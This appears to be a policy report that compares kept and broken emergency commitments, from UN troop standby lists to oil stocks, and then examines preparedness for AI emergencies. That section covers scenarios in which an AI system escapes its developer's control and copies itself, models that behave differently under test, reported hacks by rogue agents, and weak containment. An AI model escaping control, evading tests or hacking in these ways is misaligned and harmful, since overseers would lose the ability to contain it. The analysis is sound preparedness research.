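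The exercise found nearly the opposite legal problem with computers that the government already owns. The agencies were willing to help, so they needed permission more than compulsion. This gap is probably the easiest of these to close.

In 2020, projects started within days because staff at each computing centre moved them to the front of the queue. A contract or law would not automatically reproduce that speed. A company acting under orders could comply and still take three weeks to open an account, unless the order or contract set a deadline.

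## What separates commitments that are kept from those that are not

In 2020, scientists got supercomputer time within days from owners who had promised nothing beforehand, but troops that governments had formally put on call were not deployed in 1994 or 2008. A prior promise therefore seems to explain little about whether help arrives. The table compares thirteen arrangements by features that might explain more. Its veto column shows how many governments or owners could each block delivery alone. The table leaves out arrangements that nobody can call on yet, such as the Pandemic Agreement and the American computing reserve.

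| Arrangement | Trigger | Vetoes | Who pays | Owner's other need | Share of owner's holdings | Danger | Gain for contributor | Exercises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special agreements, 1945 | Security Council call | 5 | Never settled | National defence | Small in US plans | High | A say over its own troops | None | None concluded |
| UN standby list, Rwanda 1994 | UN request | 5, then each contributor | UN, late | Defence, other missions | Usually small | High | UN payments | No joint ones | All 19 refused |
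| SHIRBRIG, 2000–2009 | UN request | 5, then each contributor | Members to prepare, UN to deploy | Afghanistan, Iraq, EU rota | Small | Moderate | Common training | Yes | Staff came, full brigade never |
| EU Battlegroups, Goma 2008 | EU decision | 27 | Mostly contributors | Afghanistan, Iraq | Small | High | Little | Yes | Neither group went |
| NATO Response Force, Romania 2022 | NATO decision | 30 | Mostly contributors | Other operations | Small | Low | Own security | Yes | Troops within days |
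| African Standby Force, Niger 2023 | ECOWAS decision | Each contributor | Contributors, donors | Security at home | Unclear | High | Fewer coups nearby | Occasional | Never deployed |
| IEA oil stocks, 2026 | Joint decision | Each owner, for its own stock | Owners store, buyers pay | Own shortages | US: a quarter of capacity | None | Sales, lower prices | Yes | Released, slowly |
| Nuclear assistance, Chile 2005 | Request | The state asked | Case by case | Own patients | One hospital bed | None | Goodwill | Yes | Patient treated |
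| EU Civil Protection Pool | Request | Each contributor | Contributor, EU subsidies | Disasters at home | Small | Moderate | Subsidies | Yes | Good unless many need help at once |
| rescEU aircraft, 2019 | Request | None for hosts | Mostly the EU | Fires at home | Extra or paid-for planes | Moderate | EU money | Yes | Sent to Greece |
| Pandemic bonds, 2020 | Formula | None | Donors, then investors | None, money already paid in | Unknown | None | High interest | None | Paid on day 118 |
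| Computing consortium, 2020 | None agreed | Each owner | Owners | Ordinary research | Part of each machine's time | None | Publicity | None | Running in days |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Request to ENISA | None for governments | EU | Private customers | Unknown | None | Fees | Yes | Use is secret |

Some of these features matter less than one might expect. NATO decided in a day in 2022, although it had more potential vetoes than the EU had in 2008. The Battlegroups exercised regularly but were never deployed, whereas the pandemic bonds paid out without any rehearsal. The United States offered oil equal to about a quarter of its reserve's capacity, a far larger share than most armies have ever listed with the UN. The bonds' formula was the most precise trigger in the table but produced one of the slower results.

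### Six conditions, with exceptions

The following conditions fit the record better. Each has at least one counterexample, so they make delivery more likely but do not guarantee it.

1. The contributor gains from delivering. Governments that released oil in 2026 lowered prices for their own voters. But NATO members gained little from helping Pakistan after the 2005 earthquake, and they went.
2. Somebody other than the owner pays. The EU does this for rescEU's aircraft. France, however, sent its battalion to Romania largely at its own expense.
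3. The owner is unlikely to need the capacity at the same moment. European rescue teams had no earthquake at home in February 2023. The IEA's members did all face the same oil shortage in 2026, and still released stocks.
4. The owner has given up the right to refuse, or would lose something by refusing. Investors in the pandemic bonds could not hold back their money. SHIRBRIG's members could always refuse, yet they kept sending staff officers.
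5. The task is unlikely to get anyone killed. France could treat an injured Chilean worker without risk to its doctors. But masks for Italy endangered nobody either, and no member state offered any when Italy first asked.
6. The capacity already exists, and people already know how to deliver it. The computing consortium borrowed an application system that was in daily use. Against this, the UN created its Suez force from nothing in eleven days.

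### What research on troops adds

Some of these conditions can be checked statistically for UN peacekeeping. *Only as fast as its troop contributors* (Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman, 2021) divides the troops of 28 missions from 1991 to 2015 into units of 100. It estimates the probability that a unit that had not yet arrived would arrive in a given month, adjusting for distance, battle deaths, contingent size and other differences.

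Countries that hosted refugees from the conflict were 65 percent more likely to deploy at any given time. The UN pays every country the same rate per soldier, so the payment is worth most to armies that spend little on each one, and those armies deployed faster. Against a UN payment of $17,136 a year per soldier, Pakistan spent about $5,900 and deployed roughly twice as fast as South Africa, which spent about $53,500. The median wait was six months where parliament had to approve foreign missions and four months where it did not. Military strength helped only in a mission's early months. Long experience of peacekeeping made no clear difference, which suggests that training alone may not speed up deployment.

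These results support the conditions on gain, payment and the right to refuse, but they concern how quickly troops arrived. Governments' pledges to the UN are confidential, so Lundgren and colleagues could study only troops that eventually arrived, not governments that declined. The refugee effect may also have another explanation, because countries that admit refugees may be more willing to help the UN in general.

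The Battlegroups are more informative about outright refusal. *From EU battlegroups to Rapid Deployment Capacity* (Meyer, van Osch and Reykers, 2024) attributes their failure mainly to political disincentives. It draws on interviews with officials and unpublished memos, and van Osch had himself worked in the EU's military structures. A reform of common funding raised the shared part of an operation's costs only from about 5–10 percent to 10–15 percent. Governments worry most about the costs they cannot budget for, such as ammunition, repairs and lost equipment.

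Contributors to EU Battlegroups faced almost no consequences for refusing to deploy them. They gave military reasons why their Battlegroup did not suit the crisis, although they could have fixed the problems they named. Other leaders rarely pressed them, for fear that public blame would damage EU unity and support for later missions. Commitment then declined further. Gaps in the rota began in 2012, and by June 2022 planners had found no Battlegroup for the second half of 2023.

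In 2017 the General Assembly agreed to refund part of the cost of keeping pledged units ready to deploy within sixty days, but only if they deploy quickly when asked (Coleman, Lundgren and Oksamytna 2021, *Slow Progress on UN Rapid Deployment*). This is a sensible incentive, though a government that expects to refuse can accept the loss of the refund as a small price for refusing.

### Counting usable capacity

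A simple model shows why long lists of pledges can yield so little. Suppose that contributor $i$ promises an amount $a_i$, that a share $r_i$ of it is ready, and that the contributor will consent with probability $p_i$. The capacity planners can expect is the sum over all contributors:

$$U = \sum_i a_i \, r_i \, p_i$$

If ten governments each promise 1,000 soldiers, 60 percent of those soldiers are ready, and each government has an even chance of agreeing to send them, planners can expect 3,000 of the 10,000 promised.

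Planners have to multiply willingness by readiness separately for each contributor, because the countries willing to send troops are often not the ones with troops ready, as in the offers for Rwanda in June 1994. Suppose five governments are each 90 percent likely to agree but have only 20 percent of their troops ready, and five others have 90 percent ready but are each only 10 percent likely to agree. If each government promises 1,000 soldiers, the expected total is 1,350. Multiplying average willingness by average readiness would give 2,750, about twice as many.

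The UN found it easiest to increase the amount promised. Pledges to its standby list grew from about 72,000 personnel in 1995 to 108,400 by 2013, but Coleman and colleagues describe a wide consensus by then that the list was not working. The register that replaced it in 2015 improved readiness through inspections. Neither the list nor the register did much to make states more likely to consent to a deployment, and if the chance of consent is close to zero, the size and readiness of the pledged forces hardly matter.

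The formula still overestimates a force whose parts depend on one another. A brigade without transport or a hospital may be unable to start work. If it needs one essential unit from each of five countries, and each is independently 80 percent likely to agree, the chance of getting all five is only about 33 percent. SHIRBRIG could send its headquarters without waiting for countries to provide infantry, which may partly explain why it did so repeatedly.

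Planners also need to compare the result with what the emergency requires. Coleman and colleagues calculate that the Security Council initially authorised an average of 9,971 troops for the 29 missions it created between 1992 and 2016. The UN's rapid deployment level is meant to supply about 4,000 troops. They argue that diplomats and officials settled on a first brigade because it was politically achievable, and gradually came to treat deploying it as the whole problem. Missions that began in the 2010s got their first troops sooner than earlier missions but took longer to reach full strength.

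### Why refusals come together

Expected capacity also does not show how failures are distributed. If each of the nineteen governments on the standby list in 1994 had decided independently, with a 20 percent chance of agreeing to go to Rwanda, almost four would have agreed on average, and the chance of all nineteen refusing would have been $0.8^{19}$, or about 1.4 percent. A total refusal therefore suggests that the governments shared a reason for refusing, or that each was much less likely to agree than 20 percent. If each had a 5 percent chance of agreeing, the chance of all nineteen refusing would have been about 38 percent.

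The total refusal over Rwanda does not by itself prove that the governments' decisions were linked. People remember Rwanda because every government refused, and the UN has often asked for troops. If nineteen governments had decided independently on each of 28 missions, the chance of at least one total refusal would have been about one in three. But the governments on the list also refused to secure the camps in Zaire later that year. If all nineteen had decided independently, the probability of two total refusals in two requests would have been about one in 5,000.

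A shared reason for refusing does more harm than a low average rate of agreement. If half of all crises are so dangerous that no government will send troops, and each government agrees with a probability of 40 percent in the other half, the average is still 20 percent and the formula gives the same usable capacity. Yet the UN would get no troops at all in about half of its crises. Doubling the list to 38 governments would not help, whereas if governments decided independently, it would reduce the chance of a total refusal to 0.02 percent.

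Danger is only one reason that several countries might hold back at the same time. Forest fires in 2017 and the mask shortage in 2020 made many countries need the same resources at once. Governments may also consider what other contributors are doing. Lundgren and colleagues found that how quickly a country deployed troops was related to how its General Assembly votes compared with those of the other contributors.

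A shared shock can also make contributors more willing to help. In the oil crisis of 2026, all the IEA's members had the same reason to release their stocks, whereas the shortage of masks gave governments a shared reason to keep theirs. Before relying on several contributors, planners should therefore ask what would make them all refuse at once, and whether the emergency itself would do so.

The EU's military planners saw part of this problem early. According to Meyer and colleagues, internal papers from 2004 argued for keeping more than two Battlegroups on standby, to guard against national vetoes and simultaneous crises. Governments set the maximum at two. If each Battlegroup has a 20 percent chance of going, both will refuse 64 percent of the time, whereas all four would refuse 41 percent of the time. Even this improvement assumes that the four have different reasons for refusing. In December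 2008 Britain and Germany had partly different reasons, and neither sent its Battlegroup.

### Were the successes just easier?

Providing oil, money or computing time doesn't put lives at risk the way sending troops does. A sceptic could therefore argue that governments keep promises when it is safe to do so, and that the design of these arrangements hardly matters.

Comparing Pakistan in 2005 with Goma in 2008 supports the sceptic, because contributors paid most of the cost both times but only Goma was at war. The table also has no clear case of several governments keeping an earlier promise to send soldiers into a war that was not their own. Southern Africa's regional force, which is not in the table, comes closest with its missions in Mozambique and the eastern Congo, but some of its contributors were neighbours whose own security was at stake.

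Governments sometimes fail to deliver even when the physical danger is low, as when they kept masks for themselves in 2020 and vaccines in 2021. They also sometimes send troops into danger, as France did in Bunia in 2003 and Rwanda did in Mozambique in 2021, each for its own reasons. Among UN missions, refugees, payment and parliamentary approval still made a difference after Lundgren and colleagues adjusted for battle deaths.

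Firefighting aircraft allow a closer comparison, since the equipment and the type of danger stayed the same while the rules changed. Southern countries kept their planes in 2017, but in 2019 Greece received some through rescEU. Better rules probably helped, but 2017 was an exceptionally bad fire year across the region, so planes were also easier to spare in 2019.

The objection is therefore largely right about soldiers but much weaker for everything else. Good rules can settle who pays and who decides, but probably no rule tried so far would have made an unwilling government send a battalion to Rwanda in May 1994.

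### The case for ad hoc coalitions

If prior commitments don't change which governments send forces, governments might do better to save the cost of standby forces and assemble a coalition when they need one. Many have done so. Brosig, in *Military ad hoc coalitions and functional differentiation in interorganisational relations*, counts six military coalitions that were deployed or being planned in 2022. Karlsrud and Reykers (2025), in *Integrating ad hoc coalitions in international conflict management*, link the prominence of such coalitions to the decline of UN peacekeeping since 2014.

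In the model, $p$ is close to one for a coalition because it contains only governments that have already consented. A coalition may also avoid the vetoes of a larger organisation. The African coalitions against Boko Haram in the Lake Chad region and against armed groups in the Sahel rested on collective self-defence and the consent of the host states, so they needed no Security Council resolution, according to Global Observatory's *Can Ad Hoc Security Coalitions in Africa Bring Stability?* (2019). Large improvised deployments can also be quick. Coleman and colleagues recall that the UN got 14,000 peacekeepers to the Congo in five weeks in 1960, something its later standby systems have not made routine.

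But these examples leave out the coalitions that never formed. Nobody assembled one for Goma in December 2008, or for Rwanda in the first ten weeks of the genocide. Planners can count and inspect the capacity on a standby list before a crisis, but they learn how much a coalition will provide only after asking, and it may be nothing.

Coalitions can also be slow. The Security Council authorised a Kenyan-led security mission for Haiti in October 2023, and the first Kenyan police arrived in June 2024. In *Leveraging Ad Hoc Coalitions for More Effective UN Peace Operations*, a paper written for a UN review, Karlsrud and Reykers use Haiti to argue that coalitions also need reliable funding and administration. They add that coalitions seldom record what they learned, so the next one has to start again.

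Coalitions do not last reliably either. *Understanding the Performance, Survival and Collapse of African Ad Hoc Military Coalitions* (Cumming, van der Velde and Chafer, 2024) compares the Lake Chad force, which has survived, with the Sahel force, which collapsed. *Productive failure*, a study of the Sahel force, argues that foreign donors push African governments into such schemes, which then linger as "zombified" institutions. If that is right, a coalition can end up with standing costs of its own.

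Ad hoc coalitions can also harm existing organisations. *How Ad Hoc Coalitions Deinstitutionalize International Institutions* (Brosig and Karlsrud, 2024) examines the Lake Chad force's changing relationship with the African Union. It finds that coalitions can bypass an organisation's usual procedures, weaken its established ways of working and shift resources elsewhere. It is not yet clear whether coalitions are as good as permanent arrangements at ending conflicts. *Ad Hoc Coalitions in crises response* (Maglia, Reykers and colleagues) notes that researchers know relatively little about how conflicts develop after a coalition deploys.

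The fastest improvised responses usually built on something permanent, such as the UN officers already near Suez or the application system the computing consortium borrowed. A permanent staff of twenty planners, like SHIRBRIG's, costs far less than holding 5,000 soldiers in reserve and could give the next coalition a similar start.

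## Proposals and promises for AI emergencies, 2024 to 2026

People who plan for AI emergencies usually consider four kinds. An AI system could escape its developer's control and copy itself onto other computers. Someone could use AI to make a biological weapon, or to break into the networks that run hospitals and power grids. A small group could use it to seize power. Some planners also include the sudden failure of a large AI provider that banks and hospitals depend on, and slower harms such as mass manipulation of public opinion.

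Milder events of this sort have already happened. In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland mentions a series of hacks by rogue OpenAI agents, one of which targeted an Australian government website. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) list a case in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up spying on critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted that campaign itself, but the proposals mainly concern cases that a company could not handle alone.

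### Gaps in preparing for a loss of control

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined the escape scenario for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, and that serious unintended harm may follow.

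They found that governments and developers did not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Detection depended mostly on developers' own tests, with few outside checks, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Companies' published safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detection might not be enough to contain a system outside human control, and containment might fail altogether if the system had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. In that case, a readiness time of ten or fifteen days, which is good for a Battlegroup, would be far too slow.

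Somani and colleagues want developers to prepare fast and flexible containment measures and to practise their escalation procedures. They want governments to agree on a definition of loss of control, track computing resources and consider making companies report incidents. They also call for more international coordination, but none of their main recommendations is for a government to keep people or equipment ready to help another government.

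### Deciding when to involve other countries

Gomez and colleagues tried to define a threshold. They collected 27 features of incidents from AI law, incident databases and the rules in fields such as health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria. An assessor first asks whether AI contributed to the event and whether the event is in scope. Some events are then reported directly to other governments, before anyone has confirmed harm. These include the theft of a dangerous model, expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, and a system that has evaded its developer's control.

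For other events, the assessor looks for related incidents, rates the severity of the harm, and considers whether the harm is crossing borders, whether it can be reversed, and whether a near miss suggests that more serious harm could follow. The result is escalation to other countries, an alert that offers information or support, or no action.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented cases. Five, including the spying campaign, warranted escalation, two warranted an alert and three warranted no action. One of the two alert cases involved an exposed database from which security researchers took about 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes.

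The exercise also exposed faults in existing reporting rules. Some rules apply only once harm is confirmed, but a developer that discovers its model has been stolen cannot see what the thief does with it. The pandemic bonds had a similar fault in 2020, because they did not pay out until deaths were confirmed. Other rules cover each incident separately, so they miss harm that builds up over many small ones. Some use legal terms, such as the infringement of fundamental rights, that nobody can measure quickly.

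Developers usually see a hazard first and have the least institutional incentive to report it, which is a good argument for compulsory reporting. But compulsory reporting would still miss hazards that developers don't detect. A Russian network of more than 280 websites planted propaganda where AI developers collect training data, and ten major chatbots later repeated its claims about a third of the time. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered such campaigns, which had left no signal in any developer's systems.

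The test covered only ten cases, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently. The criteria also don't cover what happens after a request for help. Each government would respond as its own law and policy allowed, so escalation would not yet trigger pre-committed assistance as a Security Council call would under Article 43.

### Agreements drafted before the crisis

In March 2026, the British policy institute Chatham House published a broader plan, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect little binding agreement among governments until an AI crisis makes inaction untenable. They therefore want negotiators to draft treaties now, including "red lines" for unacceptable risks, so that governments could adopt them quickly in a crisis. Their precedent is an amendment on refrigerant gases that the United States and others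 had fully drafted years before governments adopted it at Kigali in 2016.

The Convention on nuclear assistance supports Wilkinson and colleagues' view of timing, since governments wrote it within five months of Chernobyl. But governments agreed that quickly partly because the Convention lets every state refuse a request. Wilkinson and colleagues would leave enforcement and burden-sharing until governments approve the final text. The Charter's drafters postponed the same questions in 1945, and the dispute over each country's share then stopped the talks on Article 43. A draft without those terms could speed up a treaty after a crisis but would do little for the first week of the response.

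Other parts of the plan come closer to pre-committed capacity. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would get a formal role and funding for crises. Allied countries would form rapid-response teams of experts, probably based in the institutes' existing network. Governments would prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions, and companies would build shutdown mechanisms into their systems.

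The essay *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* proposes putting the emergency response system under the UN, arguing that an AI emergency will not be confined to one alliance and that countries without AI expertise will need help. It calls for incident reports delivered within minutes, authenticated radio communication, and a list of emergency measures, such as slowing high-risk AI services or running critical infrastructure manually. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* argues that voluntary commitments cannot replace public authority and calls for a new International Artificial Intelligence Agency.

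The UN would bring in more countries, but it has few means of responding. Its two new AI bodies are a scientific panel and an annual dialogue, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). Allied institutes have more of the necessary experts, but they might have trouble getting access to a dangerous system running in China or another country outside the alliance. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the UN's technology office write protocols for incidents that cross borders, a step that would not need a treaty.

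### China's four phases

China has added AI to the emergency system it already uses for floods, accidents and epidemics. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, early detection, response, and rebuilding. In February 2025 a new national plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that applied the four phases to generative AI, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

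The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They recommend that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs, prepare for emergencies, act quickly when one occurs and review their response afterwards. The guidelines give China a planning framework, and its state is used to mobilising resources quickly. But the system is domestic, and Zhang and colleagues note that Chinese AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that the technical work on emergencies is far from finished.

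Their own proposal is to make Chinese developers adopt frontier safety policies, in which a company commits to specific precautions once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. Such a policy has a trigger, but the company promises only restraint with its own models, and that promise can weaken under competition. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 so that any slowdown depends on verifiable measures by its rivals.

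### Twelve capabilities at once

Mengesha and colleagues instead asked what a government would need to be able to do, whatever the emergency. Defence planners have long worked this way when they cannot predict the next war.

The researchers collected scenarios for loss of control, seizure of power, biological attack and cyberattack. For each class, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anybody intends the harm, and looked for scenarios that covered all eight combinations. They did this to avoid planning around a single favoured scenario. They then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off a model's deployment.

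A rater considers each pairing of a capability with a scenario and asks whether the capability would be applicable, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects from one to three. The full table covers 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, which makes 1,820 pairings. The team had time to cover only 13 capabilities, rated each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of experts.

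Two kinds of coordination, mobilising a country's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4 percent of scenarios, while cutting off deployment met it in 32 percent, the highest share of the 13 capabilities. Coordination seems to be useful nearly everywhere but seldom sufficient to end an emergency.

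Raters thought that governments would have to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control, compared with 38 percent for biological attacks and 36 percent for cyberattacks. Countries already have health services and cyber responders for those two kinds of attack.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable. If each of the 12 is available with a probability of 95 percent, and they fail independently, the chance of having all of them is

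$$0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$$

A government with a 95 percent chance of having each of the 12 essential capabilities would still lack at least one almost half the time. To have a 90 percent chance of having all 12, it would need about a 99.1 percent chance of having each. Adding a second, independent source for every capability would help more than making small improvements. If both sources are 95 percent reliable, the chance of having all 12 rises to 97 percent.

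When a response needs every part, it is better for failures to coincide than to be independent. The reverse was true of the UN's standby list, because the UN could have used troops from any of the nineteen governments it asked about Rwanda. If all 12 capabilities depended on one agency that worked 95 percent of the time, the government would have the full set 95 percent of the time. Spreading the 12 among a dozen countries, with no backups, would be a bad idea.

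The figure of 12 is probably too pessimistic, though. The raters could count a capability as necessary because other necessary measures depended on it, so several of the 12 may depend on one another and would fail together. An incomplete response might also limit the damage without stopping it. But Mengesha and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration of the method, and they covered only a fifth of their list, so a full assessment could find more than 12.

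### What governments and companies have promised

The promises made so far are much more limited than these plans. None of the promises in the table commits anyone to provide people, equipment or computing power for someone else's emergency.

| Promise | Who has made it or must obey it | Legally binding? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general models | The Act is, the Code is voluntary | Testing, and reports of serious incidents |
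| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Yes | A published safety framework, and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers | Yes | A published safety framework, and incident reports |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | No | Monitoring, audits and board oversight |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six states and ten companies | No | Testing, warnings, and a way to interrupt the companies' own systems |
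| Guterres's call, November 2026 | Nobody yet | No | Negotiations on a global framework |

### Reporting to whom

The reporting duties are the firmest of these commitments. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, a company has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law will allow 72 hours.

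These limits are long for a system that can copy itself in minutes, but much better than no duty at all. How much they help depends on which events count. Gomez and colleagues find that both the EU Act and the California law rely too heavily on confirmed harm, so an escape that has not yet hurt anyone might not qualify.

A report also has to reach somebody who can act on it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the laws assume an authority can trace an incident, contain it and repair the damage, but don't specify how it would do so. Even if a company meets its 24-hour reporting deadline, the official who receives the report might have nobody to send.

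Most countries have less than this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a Chinese-led group with foreign contributors, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report also found marked gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises. It would have missed any secret arrangements between allies, but those would be of little use to other countries.

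### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

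Trump called the document "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as Eastland reports. The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim to" meet by that date too, according to the White House wording in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

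These measures could prevent some incidents and catch others early, but they concern each company's own models and do not oblige it to help a rival, a government or a victim. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of several other technology companies, including Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder, attended the signing lunch but did not sign. This matters for emergencies because Microsoft and Amazon run two of the largest cloud services, where an escaped system might well rent its computers.

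The federal government is still planning its own part. In October, Trump announced a task force that will coordinate AI policy and is due to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### The Paris Call

President Macron's Paris Call of 9 November 2026 goes further on cooperation. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign.

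The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for testing models, publish non-sensitive results and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents, including possible losses of control. Governments also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to set up mechanisms for interrupting their systems. Of all the voluntary promises, this comes closest to providing capacity, although each company would use the mechanisms on its own models and presumably decide for itself when to do so.

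On joint action, the signatories agreed only to study whether to create a specific mechanism for international cooperation. The French presidency's statement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). At the meeting, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed to mobilise the expertise of his country's AI Security Institute. The reported offer did not specify how many specialists Britain would provide, how soon or for what kind of event. The UN's 1995 standby list had similar gaps.

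### A framework within a year

At a conference in Barbados on 23 November, two weeks after the Paris meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres asked UN members to develop "within the next year" a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* reports that he suggested common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight as first steps.

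None of these steps would create a response team or a reserve, though a shared way of assessing risks could help governments recognise an emergency. The deadline is clearer than Article 43's "as soon as possible", but a secretary-general cannot make states negotiate, and the United States and China are competing for the lead in AI. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so most of the year he has allowed will pass under his successor.

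## Committing computing power and specialists for AI incidents

A government dealing with an AI incident could use computing power to run the model involved under controlled conditions, which its specialists might need to do to examine it. In a cyberattack, they would also use it to search important software for flaws before the attackers found them, and to test that each repair fixed the flaw without breaking anything else. They might also run defensive AI systems that monitor networks for intruders around the clock.

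Testing AI models, searching for software flaws and making repairs require different computing resources. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much stronger US government testing centre, and cites an estimate that examining the most advanced models would take only 128 to 512 top-end chips. Those chips would have to be in one extremely secure place, because some tests require the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and anyone who copied the weights would have the model. Searching for software flaws may need many more chips, but each program can be searched separately, so several chip owners could share the work. Repairs mostly need ordinary servers set up like the systems people use.

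### Why the model may matter more than the chips

Extra chips help only if responders have a good enough model to run on them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many in an earlier version using Anthropic's previous best model. Running the older model on ten times as many chips would not necessarily have closed that gap.

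Responders also need permission to use a model's full abilities. Developers make their public models refuse requests that look like hacking, but writing a working attack is often the surest way to prove that a flaw is real. Volker Dusch, a security engineer who helps maintainers of software written in the programming language PHP, reports in the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) that the available models cannot help with some harder cases, or refuse to. He can then step in because he has access to models with extended cyber capabilities.

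A company can grant this kind of access within hours, since nobody has to move a machine, and can withdraw it just as quickly.

### Project Glasswing

The largest test of lending a model to defenders began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access to scan their own and open-source software.

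Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million of output. In June the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet security requirements first. In October, Anthropic moved the members into a broader access programme for security professionals.

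Glasswing was a gift of a stated size, but nobody had a right to call on it. Anthropic chose the recipients and set the rules, and it suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to run such work. The partners had a reason to take part because each could repair its own products first, but that would not necessarily lead them to help outsiders.

Early on, flaws were found faster than they were repaired. By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and outside security firms had checked most of a sample of 1,752 findings that the model rated as serious. About 91 percent were real flaws, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had repaired 75. Across all severities, it had reported 1,596 flaws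 in 281 projects, and 97 of those flaws had known repairs, according to the dashboard quoted by Openwall (2026).

Anthropic says the gap exists partly because most maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixes, and because some fixes go unannounced. But several maintainers said they were badly short of time, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly, so more computing power would only have added to their backlog.

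Companies repairing their own code did better than open-source projects, despite using a weaker model. In three weeks, business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. The two groups' flaws may not have been equally hard to fix, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference to staffing, since open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. AI can also take over part of the repair work, though someone still has to decide whether to accept its patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer who had been sceptical, called some AI-written patches "pretty good", according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*.

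### Companies as contributors

A treaty among governments could not deliver this capacity by itself, because companies own most of the world's AI chips and nearly all of the strongest models, and employ most of the people who understand them. The Federation's proposed cluster would have at most 512 chips. According to the Federation, Colossus, a data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI, has 200,000. The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $10 million in mid-2025. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole budget would rent about 570 chips for a year, leaving nothing for staff.

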